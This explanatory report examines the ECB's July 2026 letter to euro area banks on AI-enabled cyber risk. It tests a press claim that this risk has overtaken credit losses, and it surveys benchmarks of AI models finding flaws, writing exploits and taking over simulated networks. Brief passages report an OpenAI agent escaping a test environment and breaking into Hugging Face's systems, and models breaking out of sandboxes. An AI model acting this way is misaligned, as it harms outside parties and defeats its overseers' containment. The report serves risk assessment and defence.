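# The European Central Bank's 2026 warning on AI-driven cyber risk to banks

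## What did the ECB say, and did it call AI-driven cyber risk the top threat?

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the euro area and has supervised its largest banks since 2014. On 7 July 2026 the chair of its Supervisory Board, Claudia Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, warned the chief executives of those banks about AI-driven cyber risk, the risk of loss or disruption from cyberattacks that artificial intelligence makes faster, cheaper or more numerous. She gave them until 31 October to submit a plan. On 5 August the Swedish business news site Realtid published Colliander's *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (2026) (roughly, "The new threat to the banks is spelled AI, not credit"). According to the site's one-line summary, the ECB was sounding the alarm as AI-driven cyber risk replaced credit losses as the banks' biggest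 threat.

Buch did not rank the risks to banks or mention credit losses. The comparison with credit losses came from a report on what bankers say worries them. Surveys had produced similar results for years before the AI models that worried the ECB came out.

### The supervisor, its banks and their risks

Bank supervisors check whether a bank holds enough capital, lends sensibly and keeps its systems running, and they can order it to fix any problems they find. The ECB directly supervises about 110 "significant institutions", euro area banks considered too large or important to leave to national authorities. Katanich names Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander among them in *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*. Each significant institution has a Joint Supervisory Team (JST), which includes EU and national supervisors, according to MLex's *Big banks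 should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31* (2026). Frank Elderson, who is Buch's deputy on the Supervisory Board and also sits on the Executive Board that runs the ECB from day to day, did much of the talking before the letter went out.

Lending is most of what these banks do. Credit risk is the risk that borrowers will not repay, and the resulting losses are called credit losses. Cyber risk is a type of operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

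The Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026) reported in January that almost 80% of European banks cite cyber risk and data security as a driver of operational risk, well ahead of fraud at 55.3%. This makes cyber risk the top item within operational risk, but it doesn't show how operational risk as a whole compares with credit risk.

Credit losses wear down a bank's capital, usually over months or years, while a cyberattack can stop a bank from operating even if it has plenty of capital. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, gave the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the largest bank in the world by assets. In 2023, its New York branch was hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay. The bank's finances were strong, but the attack disrupted settlement of US government bond trades, and the bank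 reportedly sent a courier across downtown Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

The two are sometimes hard to separate. Elderson also described criminals who used AI-generated identities to invent thousands of customers and borrow in their names. The fraud cost the bank millions in unpaid loans.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Buch's warning mainly concerns the stage of a cyberattack when the attacker finds a way in, often through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up. To use the flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Writing one has traditionally taken skill and patience.

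Defenders fix a vulnerability with a patch, a software change that removes it. The software's maker has to write the patch, and then every bank that runs the software has to install it, preferably after testing that it breaks nothing else. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when the people who could fix it do not know that it exists, so there is no patch to install.

A lot depends on whether banks install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose a software maker publishes a patch and a bank needs three weeks to test and install it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. If they then need two months to build an exploit, the bank will have installed the patch well before they finish. But if they need only an afternoon, the bank is exposed for most of those three weeks, even though it patches as quickly as before.

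### From May to July 2026

The ECB's worry was prompted by Mythos, a model launched in April 2026 by the US developer Anthropic, which the company says can find and exploit zero-days in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. According to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), the company offered it through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for a small group of US technology, cybersecurity, financial and open-source software firms, so that they could start preparing their defences early. Euro area banks were not in the group.

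Elderson discussed this in an interview with the ECB's Supervision Newsletter. Statement's *AI Is Reshaping Cyber Threats, ECB Warns Banks to Act* (2026) reported on 13 May that he had argued that banks without access to Mythos had to act, and that their lack of access was a reason to move faster.

By then ECB supervisors were already questioning banks about their preparedness, and on Tuesday 26 May they called them to a meeting. Canepa reported for Reuters the next day that the programme included a presentation by a US bank that did have access to Mythos. His source was Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, who had only days left in office. De Guindos told reporters on 27 May that banks large and small had to invest more in cybersecurity, and that "cyber is becoming more and more important". He did not compare cyber risk with any other risk.

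A week later, on 3 June, Elderson told a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich that a "dear CEO letter" was on its way. His speech is the fullest public statement of the ECB's reasoning before July, and that reasoning is mostly economic. A sophisticated attack used to require deep expertise and weeks or months of trial and error, which kept many criminals out. Elderson called this barrier the "price of admission". Banks had raised it through years of investment, pushing many attackers towards easier targets. He now expected it to fall, because tools like Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities much faster, combine several minor ones into a serious attack, and work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The cost of finding and exploiting one more vulnerability might drop by orders of magnitude.

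In the same speech, Elderson said that cyberattacks had so far disrupted payment channels, delayed services to customers and in a few cases caused notable losses, but that none had threatened the viability of a major bank. That would be an odd point to make if he believed cyberattacks were already the gravest threat banks face, though it is consistent with believing that they are quickly becoming more dangerous.

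Later in June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with built-in safeguards, as Katanich reported. Buch's letter followed on 7 July. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, issued its own warning about frontier AI models. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) defines these as advanced models that can materially affect cyberattack or defence.

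### Buch's diagnosis

The letter, reference SSM-2026-0301, is three pages long, plus annexes. Most of it describes what the plans should contain, mainly faster patching, better monitoring and closer checks on suppliers. The description of the risk itself takes up little more than the first paragraph.

Buch wrote that AI models can now identify vulnerabilities and generate working exploits faster than ever before, which shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. She added in an annex that a prudent bank assumes attackers will break through its outer defences, possibly using zero-days. She also referred to a higher probability of incidents, but did not quantify it or estimate losses.

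Buch called AI-driven cyber risk a long-term shift rather than a passing phenomenon or "a risk tied to any single tool". Mythos dominated the press coverage, but the letter names neither the model nor its developer. Leaving them out is useful because a chief executive who thinks of the risk as a Mythos problem might reasonably hope that Anthropic keeps access to the model restricted, or that the excitement turns out to be marketing. Banco de España had argued in the spring that even if Mythos proved not to be markedly better than its rivals, it would still be another step in the steady improvement of the tools available to attackers, and that several tools of similar strength would probably follow.

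Buch wrote that these developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly amplify the speed and scale at which existing ones materialise. This part of her diagnosis fits worst with the August headline, and it differs from Colliander's description of supervisors and banks turning their attention to a new category of risk. Banks already knew about unpatched software, ageing systems and dependence on outside suppliers. Many had open findings on these points from ECB inspections and the 2024 cyber stress test. Buch told them to deal with those findings without delay, since a weakness that was tolerable against slow attackers may not be tolerable against fast ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already set binding rules, which she described as still valid.

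The letter does not contain the word "credit". The closest reference is in the last sentence of the annex on focus areas, where Buch suggested that banks consider whether their risk appetite frameworks, the rules on how much of each risk a bank will accept, still suit current conditions, including where they affect "origination policies", or policies on granting loans. Presumably, a borrower with poor cyber defences might become unable to repay, which would make cyber risk a cause of credit risk without making either one the bigger risk.

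In the letter, Buch also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free banks' time. She left further relief to case-by-case decisions, focusing on work that ties up a bank's technology risk staff, but did not offer to ease supervision of lending.

### How the headline came about

Two reports on the letter appeared on 5 August, four weeks after it went out. Hodge (2026) covered it for the trade publication Compliance Week in *ECB wants top bank CEOs to set out plans*, a headline that accurately reflects the letter. The other report, from Realtid, is the one that ranks AI-driven cyber risk as the top threat.

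The boldest wording is in Realtid's summary, the line that search engines and social media display under a headline. Translated from Swedish, it reads "ECB sounds the alarm when AI-driven cyber risk replaces credit losses", meaning replaces them as the banks' biggest threat. Read strictly, the summary attributes only the alarm to the ECB, and the claim that cyber risk has replaced credit losses is Realtid's own, stated as fact. Most people would come away believing that the ECB had said both.

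The article itself is more careful than its headline about who holds which view. Colliander opened by declaring that credit losses are no longer the sector's greatest threat, then wrote that supervisors, consultants and the banks themselves had begun to shift their attention during 2026. He traced this shift to Buch's letter, which he cited via Euronews. He also wrote that the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe" on 7 July, though the board had raised it in June. He described Mythos and a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. All of this supports the view that AI-driven cyber risk is serious and growing, but none of it involves credit.

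The rest comes from two articles published on the same day in the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial. One reported that Spain's former savings banks had hired the consultancy KPMG to draw up a plan against threats like Mythos. Colliander took this as a sign that banks are organising their risk work around cyber risk rather than traditional losses. One consulting contract is weak evidence for that, because a bank can commission a cyber plan without cutting back its work on credit risk.

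The comparison comes entirely from the other article. According to Colliander, El Confidencial reported that bankers in 2026 say they worry more about cyber risks than about credit losses. He gave the report one sentence, without figures, and did not say who asked the bankers, how many answered or what the question was. The survey or interviews behind the claim are therefore unconfirmed. Colliander cited no ECB statement later than the July letter, and no separate one from August has surfaced.

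The missing survey may be one that Elderson cited in a footnote to his June speech, in which 86% of banks' chief risk officers counted cyber and technology risk among their top priorities for the year ahead and 62% counted credit risk. If El Confidencial drew on that footnote, or on the survey behind it, that would link the Realtid summary to an ECB document. This is a guess, and other surveys would fit as well. ABA Banking Journal's *Cybersecurity, fraud top list of risk concerns among bank boards, executives* (2026) reported in April that 92% of the US bank directors and executives in one poll named cybersecurity a top risk, against 60% for credit.

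### How much of the claim holds

Realtid can fairly call the warning an alarm. Elderson had said in June that the aim was "not about creating a sense of alarm, but rather a sense of urgency", but a letter telling 110 banks to act immediately and report back by a fixed date will look like an alarm to most people.

The ranking is not the ECB's. Elderson's footnote comes closest to it in the ECB's published words, but it reports the opinion of risk officers, not supervisors. He cited the 86% as evidence that bank managers had become more aware of the danger, which he was using to explain why the financial sector had coped fairly well with cyberattacks up to then.

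There is good evidence that bankers put cyber risk ahead of credit risk, in the sense that more of them listed it among their main concerns. The figures in the footnote come from *Shifting priorities* (2026), an annual survey by the consultancy EY and the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms. Between September and November 2025 they questioned risk chiefs at 101 banks in 31 countries, a fifth of them European. Each risk chief picked the five risks that would demand most of their attention over the coming year, so one who thought credit was by far the biggest danger and put cyber risk fifth would count equally towards both percentages. The cyber category also included problems with the design and roll-out of a bank's own digital systems, which can happen without an attacker.

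Attention is also an odd measure of a risk's size. Banks have spent centuries learning to manage bad loans, and a risk officer may well spend more time on a risk that changes every month than on one that costs more money. The answers still have some value, because they come from people whose job is to worry about banks. EY and IIF found that concerns about AI had "only cemented" cyber and technology risk in first place, but that was about five months before Mythos came out.

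"Replaces" is the least supported part of the Realtid headline, because cyber risk was already the top risk before 2026. In the previous edition of the same survey, 75% of risk chiefs named it as a leading concern, and Outsourcing Today's *Latest EY and IIF survey reveals cybersecurity as top risk* noted that this was its third year running in first place. The Diplomat's *Cybersecurity remains the top risk for European banks on a 12-month horizon* covered an edition in which 82% of risk chiefs at 17 large European banks called it the biggest threat to their business over the next 12 months, compared with 73% worldwide. Most of the Realtid headline, apart from the mention of AI, would have fit that edition too.

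Credit risk, meanwhile, moved up notably in the 2026 edition compared with the year before, and EY highlighted the rise in the headline of its press release, *Banks race to adapt as traditional risks rebound and new threats accelerate* (2026). Risk chiefs were worried about defaults by overstretched consumers and about the growth of private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other firms that are not banks. Weaknesses in the handling of collateral had recently come to light in private credit.

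## What can AI models now do in a cyberattack?

By December 2026, the strongest AI models could carry out the main technical stages of a cyberattack without human help, at least in tests. They could find flaws in widely used software, turn some of them into working exploits, and move from machine to machine until they controlled a simulated company network. On average, models released in late 2025 had got about a third of the way through an easier network. None of these tests used a bank's network or had a security team trying to remove the model.

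The measurements come mostly from Anthropic, which tests its own models, and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models from several developers.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker who wants to steal from a company or shut it down first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, an employee who opens a malicious attachment, or a vulnerability in the company's software. To use a vulnerability, someone has to find it and then build an exploit for it. The first machine the attacker reaches is rarely the one they want. In a bank, for example, a receptionist's computer should be well separated from the payment system. The attacker therefore has to look around, gain further access rights and move on to other systems.

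The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the same month as its public warning, lists the parts of this work that attackers could hand to AI models. They include finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, adapting the exploits to a chosen target and spreading through the network after the break-in. The ESRB describes such attacks as "fully automated", although people still have to set them up and choose the victim. It qualifies the phrase in a footnote, explaining that attackers can build AI agents, models that take one action after another towards a goal, into a pipeline that runs without human intervention.

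Most tests cover only one of these jobs, and a model can be very good at one and mediocre at the next.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called the model "extremely autonomous" and compared its skills to those of an advanced security researcher.

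Anthropic's evidence consisted largely of examples. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to search for zero-days and build exploits for them, and published what it achieved. A developer that does this chooses which successes to show, and outsiders can't easily tell how many searches failed for each success. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that such accounts help showcase a model, but that they would have preferred precise benchmarks (standardised tests). They added that in April no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to show what Mythos Preview could do.

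The public benchmark CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities by triggering each flaw to prove that it is real. Mythos Preview's reported score was 83.1%. This task is easier than a full attack. An attacker also has to trigger a flaw, but many flaws that crash a program can't be used to break into it, and a human or another program had already found the flaws in the test.

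Anthropic has since run a larger test of the same kind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of a new model released on 9 November. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off, or about 150 fewer. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, either model's training data may have included some of them, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation.

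Models can't have memorized flaws that nobody had found before, and the best evidence that they can find such flaws comes from Mozilla. Its engineers worked with Anthropic throughout 2026, using successive Claude models to search the Firefox browser for bugs. Pogorelec quoted one of the engineers, Brian Grinstead, as saying that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Grinstead is an enthusiastic partner of Anthropic's and gave no counts, so the size of the gain is hard to judge, but the model still found more bugs in software that had already been searched thoroughly.

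### Building exploits

Modern software isolates its parts from one another, so an attacker who exploits one flaw usually gains access to only a small part of the system. Breaking out of that part takes a chain of further steps that used to require rare expertise. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic's greatest worry about Mythos Preview concerned these steps.

Two academic benchmarks for this skill appeared within weeks of the model. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench around 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the component of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. The model being tested receives the flawed version of V8 together with the patch and has to build an exploit, which is roughly an attacker's position when a patch is out and a bank has not yet installed it. A program scores each attempt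 on 16 abilities in five levels. At the top level, the attacker can run any code inside V8, which is comparable to taking over a browser tab.

Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models released since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, made any progress on the next stage. Each model had six attempts per vulnerability, and Mythos Preview reached the top level at least once on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached that level under the same conditions, though one did on two vulnerabilities with the help of private software built around it. Anthropic ran its own models, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

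Lee also looked closely at a few of the attempts. In one, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that he and another specialist had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique, so the model is unlikely to have simply copied somebody's work.

ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and several partner institutions, is broader, covering 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the core of the Linux operating system and many open-source projects. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157, and Opus 4.6 for 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview got in through a flaw other than the assigned one. ExploitGym doesn't count those as successes, though a real attacker would.

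A score of 157 out of 898 is only about 17%, and the testers had switched off some of the protections that real software would have. But the test also had a two-hour limit, and a real attacker can leave a model running for longer. The tenfold gap between two models from the same company stands out, and the older one was still among the strongest available in February.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well models can steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency automatically. All the thefts were simulated. The researchers used 12 attacks that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Twelve cases are few, and banks don't keep their deposits in smart contracts, so the result is better evidence of the models'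 skill than of how much a bank could lose.

AI models have since become even better at building exploits. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Opus 5 is itself newer and stronger than Opus 4.6.

### Taking over a network

A good exploit gets an attacker past one defence. To test whether models can continue an attack from there, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

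AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the version available in April, which was the first model to finish the simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, posted on 13 May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that simulation, which includes industrial control systems.

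The ESRB presented these results to Europe's financial authorities, writing that the latest models complete all the steps of The Last Ones, whereas models from the end of 2025 completed 34% on average. That comparison overstates the improvement, because "all steps" describes the newer models' successful attempts, while 34%, or about 11 steps, is an average over all attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 69%, so the average result doubled within a few months, which is still alarming.

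These results may not carry over to a large bank. The simulated attacker in The Last Ones starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. No one monitors the network, much of the usual security software is missing, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank should be better defended, but many banks have old systems and unpatched software that ECB inspectors have already complained about, and an attacker could start with those.

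AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving, using shorter tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a single self-contained system. It measures or estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

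In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase per year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of about four months, so AISI's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the fast pace.

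The exact abilities of the newest models are much less certain. AISI had only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people took on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not show its limits. It did this even though AISI capped how much text each model could read and write per task, which lowers scores.

In May, AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its next major result suggests that rapid progress has continued, though it doesn't update the estimated doubling time. AISI had spent the intervening months building harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for the hardest of them.

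The
 designers of The Last Ones deliberately built in a route to full control. Zero Energy has no such route, and its security controls are stronger. Its security design was also reviewed, as a careful company's would be, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model attacking Zero Energy therefore has to find mistakes that the designers did not know they had made, which is much closer to what a real intruder does.

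OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The network was not simply easy, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | AISI's report |
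|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | December 2026 |
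| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That low figure is consistent with the ESRB's warning in its July note that AI models lower the "price of admission" for attackers. But $50 is not quite what an attacker would pay, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop OpenAI's customers from doing this. A criminal would first have to get around them or obtain a model without them. Thesis9 also noted that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that again no security team was monitoring the network.

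That last gap, the lack of anyone watching for intruders, matters most for banks, which employ people to do this. These results can't show whether an attack that took five hours with nobody watching would succeed against active defenders. AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time response to its simulations. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC believes organisations must reassess their resilience now.

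Outside simulations, an OpenAI agent undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

### Was Mythos exceptional?

Anthropic made Mythos Preview look uniquely dangerous by holding it back, but sceptics soon objected that much smaller models find many of the same flaws. They usually cite a demonstration by AISLE, an AI security company, that used small open-source models, which anyone can download and run. If these models can find those flaws, Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than Anthropic suggested.

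The sceptics have a point, and a figure Anthropic supplied when it launched Mythos 5.2 partly supports their claim. Pogorelec reported that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by all the other frontier models the firm tried. Anthropic presented this as a strength, and it is one, but it also means that each of the rest was also found by at least one rival model. Those rivals were large models, so the figure supports only the weaker version of the sceptics' claim.

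One reply is that a model given a short passage of code to check has already had help, because recognising a flaw there is far easier than searching a program with millions of lines for a passage worth examining. A model that flags nearly everything will also flag the real flaws, but an engineer must then sort them from the false ones. A fair comparison would give small and large models the same whole program, without pointing them to any passage, and count false alarms as well as real flaws found.

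The other reply is that turning flaws into working exploits matters more than finding them. On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the vulnerabilities, as the sceptics would expect, but only Mythos Preview could regularly turn them into full exploits. Cheng and colleagues have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outside academics designed the benchmark and verified the results. AISI, which doesn't sell Claude models, also found in April that Mythos Preview had a clear lead over Opus 4.6. The sceptics' case about discovery remains strong, but this evidence weakens their case about the later stages of an attack.

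But the lead over other large developers was short. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. Five weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of this level would be widely available within six to twelve months. It is unclear which company is ahead now, because AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models.

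The sceptics' argument should not reassure banks. *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cited the AISLE demonstration as a reason for more concern because it showed that the threat had already arrived. If a small free model can find the flaws in a bank's software, keeping Mythos away from criminals protects the bank less than Anthropic's caution suggests.

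## Why does faster discovery of flaws leave banks exposed?

Banks have always needed time to deal with each patch, which was tolerable when attackers were also slow. AI models speed up attackers and uncover more flaws, so banks have more patches to install and less time for each. By the end of November 2026, more than twice as many flaws had been published that year as in all of 2025. The number that attackers used had also risen, but by less.

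### From discovery to patch

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and, by convention, allows time for a patch before going public, often as long as 90 days for a serious flaw. The patch normally comes out together with an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, the public catalogue that numbers each known flaw. From that day, attackers also know about the flaw.

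The bank's security staff start by finding out which systems run the affected software. They score each flaw by how severe it is, how likely attackers are to use it and how much damage they could do at that bank. They then test and deploy the patches, starting with those for the highest-scoring flaws.

A public announcement of a flaw often contains only a description or a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real. Attackers still have to turn it into something that works against a chosen company. This used to take human experts days or weeks, according to the ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the full text of its summer warning. Frontier AI models can do it in minutes or hours. The board calls this a collapse of "defensive time buffers", the time defenders have to patch a vulnerability between its discovery and its use in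 attacks.

The patch itself helps attackers. It changes the faulty part of a program and leaves most of the rest alone, so comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the flaw was. Specialists have long done this by hand. The ESRB wrote in its July note that even current models can do it consistently and very quickly, and that getting from patch to exploit can now take much less than a day. The ExploitBench tests, in which Mythos Preview did so well, measured much the same skill. Software makers can't avoid this, because their customers need the patch and some who download it will be attackers.

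AI also makes the private stage before disclosure less safe for banks. Ninety days of secrecy protect a bank only if nobody else finds the same flaw in that time. That was reasonably likely when finding a flaw took a rare specialist several months, but it is less likely now that rival AI models find many of the same ones.

### The exposure window

The danger to a bank depends on the gap between its own speed and the attackers'. Counting both times from the day the patch comes out:

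exposure window = max(0, time to deploy the patch − time to a working exploit)

The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero, since a bank that patches before attackers have an exploit gains nothing from patching even earlier. A hypothetical bank that needs 14 days to deploy a patch is never exposed if attackers need 21 days to build an exploit, but it is exposed for 13 days if they need only one.

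The formula also shows why a bank might not notice the problem coming. If attackers cut the time they need to exploit a flaw from 21 days to 15, the hypothetical bank is no worse off. Once that time falls below 14 days, each further day they save adds a day of exposure. A bank's record of safe patching is therefore weak evidence of how it will do once exploits take hours.

With a zero-day, a working exploit exists before the patch does, so the time to exploit, measured from the patch's release, is negative. If attackers start a week before the release, a bank that takes 14 days to install the patch is exposed for 21 days. For the first seven, it can only rely on its other defences.

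The ESRB expects "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers work out what a patch fixes before anyone can test and deploy it on a critical system. If it is right, banks can shorten these windows but can't eliminate them. An exposed bank won't necessarily be breached, because attackers still have to pick it as a target and reach the flawed system, and its staff may notice them.

### When patches pile up

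So far the invented bank has had only one patch to install. Now suppose it can install 40 critical patches a week but receives 60. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after 12 weeks 240 patches are waiting.

If staff handle the patches in order of arrival, a new patch waits six weeks before anyone starts on it. With the usual 14 days added, deployment takes 56 days, so an exploit that appears after one day leaves the bank exposed for 55 days instead of 13. In this example, the increase in patches adds more exposure than the faster exploits did. Raising capacity to 60 patches a week would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear it in another 12 weeks, the bank would have to double its capacity to 80 a week.

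Organisations were already falling behind on patching before the frontier models arrived. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, cited a Verizon report in which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws the US government lists as known to be under attack. They also had nearly 50% more of these flaws to patch in 2025. These figures cover organisations of all kinds, and banks may well do better.

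A sensible bank ranks flaws by severity and fixes the worst first, which works as long as few are severe. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 and counts 7 or more as "high" and 9 or more as "critical". According to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), more than half of all flaws published in August 2026 scored high or critical, so a bank can't tell from those ratings alone which to fix first.

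Google's analysts apply a stricter test, reserving "high-risk" for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale, with a direct impact and no major obstacle. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that about 3% of August's flaws met that standard. Most flaws that the severity score marks as urgent are apparently not that urgent, but someone has to check them. The ESRB pointed out that banks assess each vulnerability individually against the systems it affects, which takes time and can become the bottleneck.

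The US cybersecurity agency CISA has moved away from ranking flaws by score. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four questions that CISA has ordered federal agencies to ask since June: whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The order doesn't apply to European banks, but they can ask the same questions.

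Even this method rates flaws one at a time, and attackers can combine them. One minor flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory, and another might let an attacker overwrite data, but only at a known location. Together they could give the attacker control of the program, though neither is much use alone. A hundred unpatched minor flaws on one system make 4,950 possible pairs. Nearly all would be useless, and no human attacker would have had the patience to check them all, but a model might be able to. An overloaded bank also leaves minor flaws for last. The ESRB lists this among the drawbacks of ranking by risk.

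### Patch quickly or test first

A bank that is short of time could skip testing patches, but the ESRB warned that less testing increases the risk of outages. It said that too many critical patches at once may force financial institutions to choose between that risk and staying exposed.

Its example of what a bad update can do is the CrowdStrike outage. In July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed Windows computers around the world without any attacker being involved. The ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. Unlike a security patch, the update changed what the software looked for and did not fix a vulnerability. It also went to customers' machines automatically, so banks had no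 chance to test it, but a bank that installed every patch on arrival would be in roughly the same position.

Faulty patches are rare, but a bank that installs enough patches will eventually install a faulty one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one untested patch in 500 brings down an important system. At 60 patches a week, the bank can expect an outage about every eight weeks. Whether that is better or worse than two weeks of exposure depends on the system. For a public website that attackers probe all day, it probably makes sense to patch first and repair any damage afterwards. A payment system deep inside the network is harder for attackers to reach, and an outage there would do much more harm, so the case for testing first is stronger.

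Banks can't make this choice freely, because financial rules require them to follow set procedures when they change their systems, including testing, validation and risk assessment. The ESRB accepts that these procedures are necessary for stability but may slow down defence. Buch's call for faster patching in her letter therefore partly conflicts with rules that exist to prevent another outage like the one CrowdStrike caused.

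Old systems are more exposed because their designers often gave little thought to security, which makes the systems hard to improve, and because some no longer get support from their makers. If a system never gets a patch, it stays exposed until the bank shields it from the rest of the network or replaces it.

A bank also has to wait for others to fix much of its software. If a supplier runs the system, the supplier's delay adds to the bank's own, and suppliers may be slower to use AI to write and deploy patches. Many banks share the same suppliers, so one supplier's delay can endanger several banks at once. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, often depend on a few maintainers and may not have enough people to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

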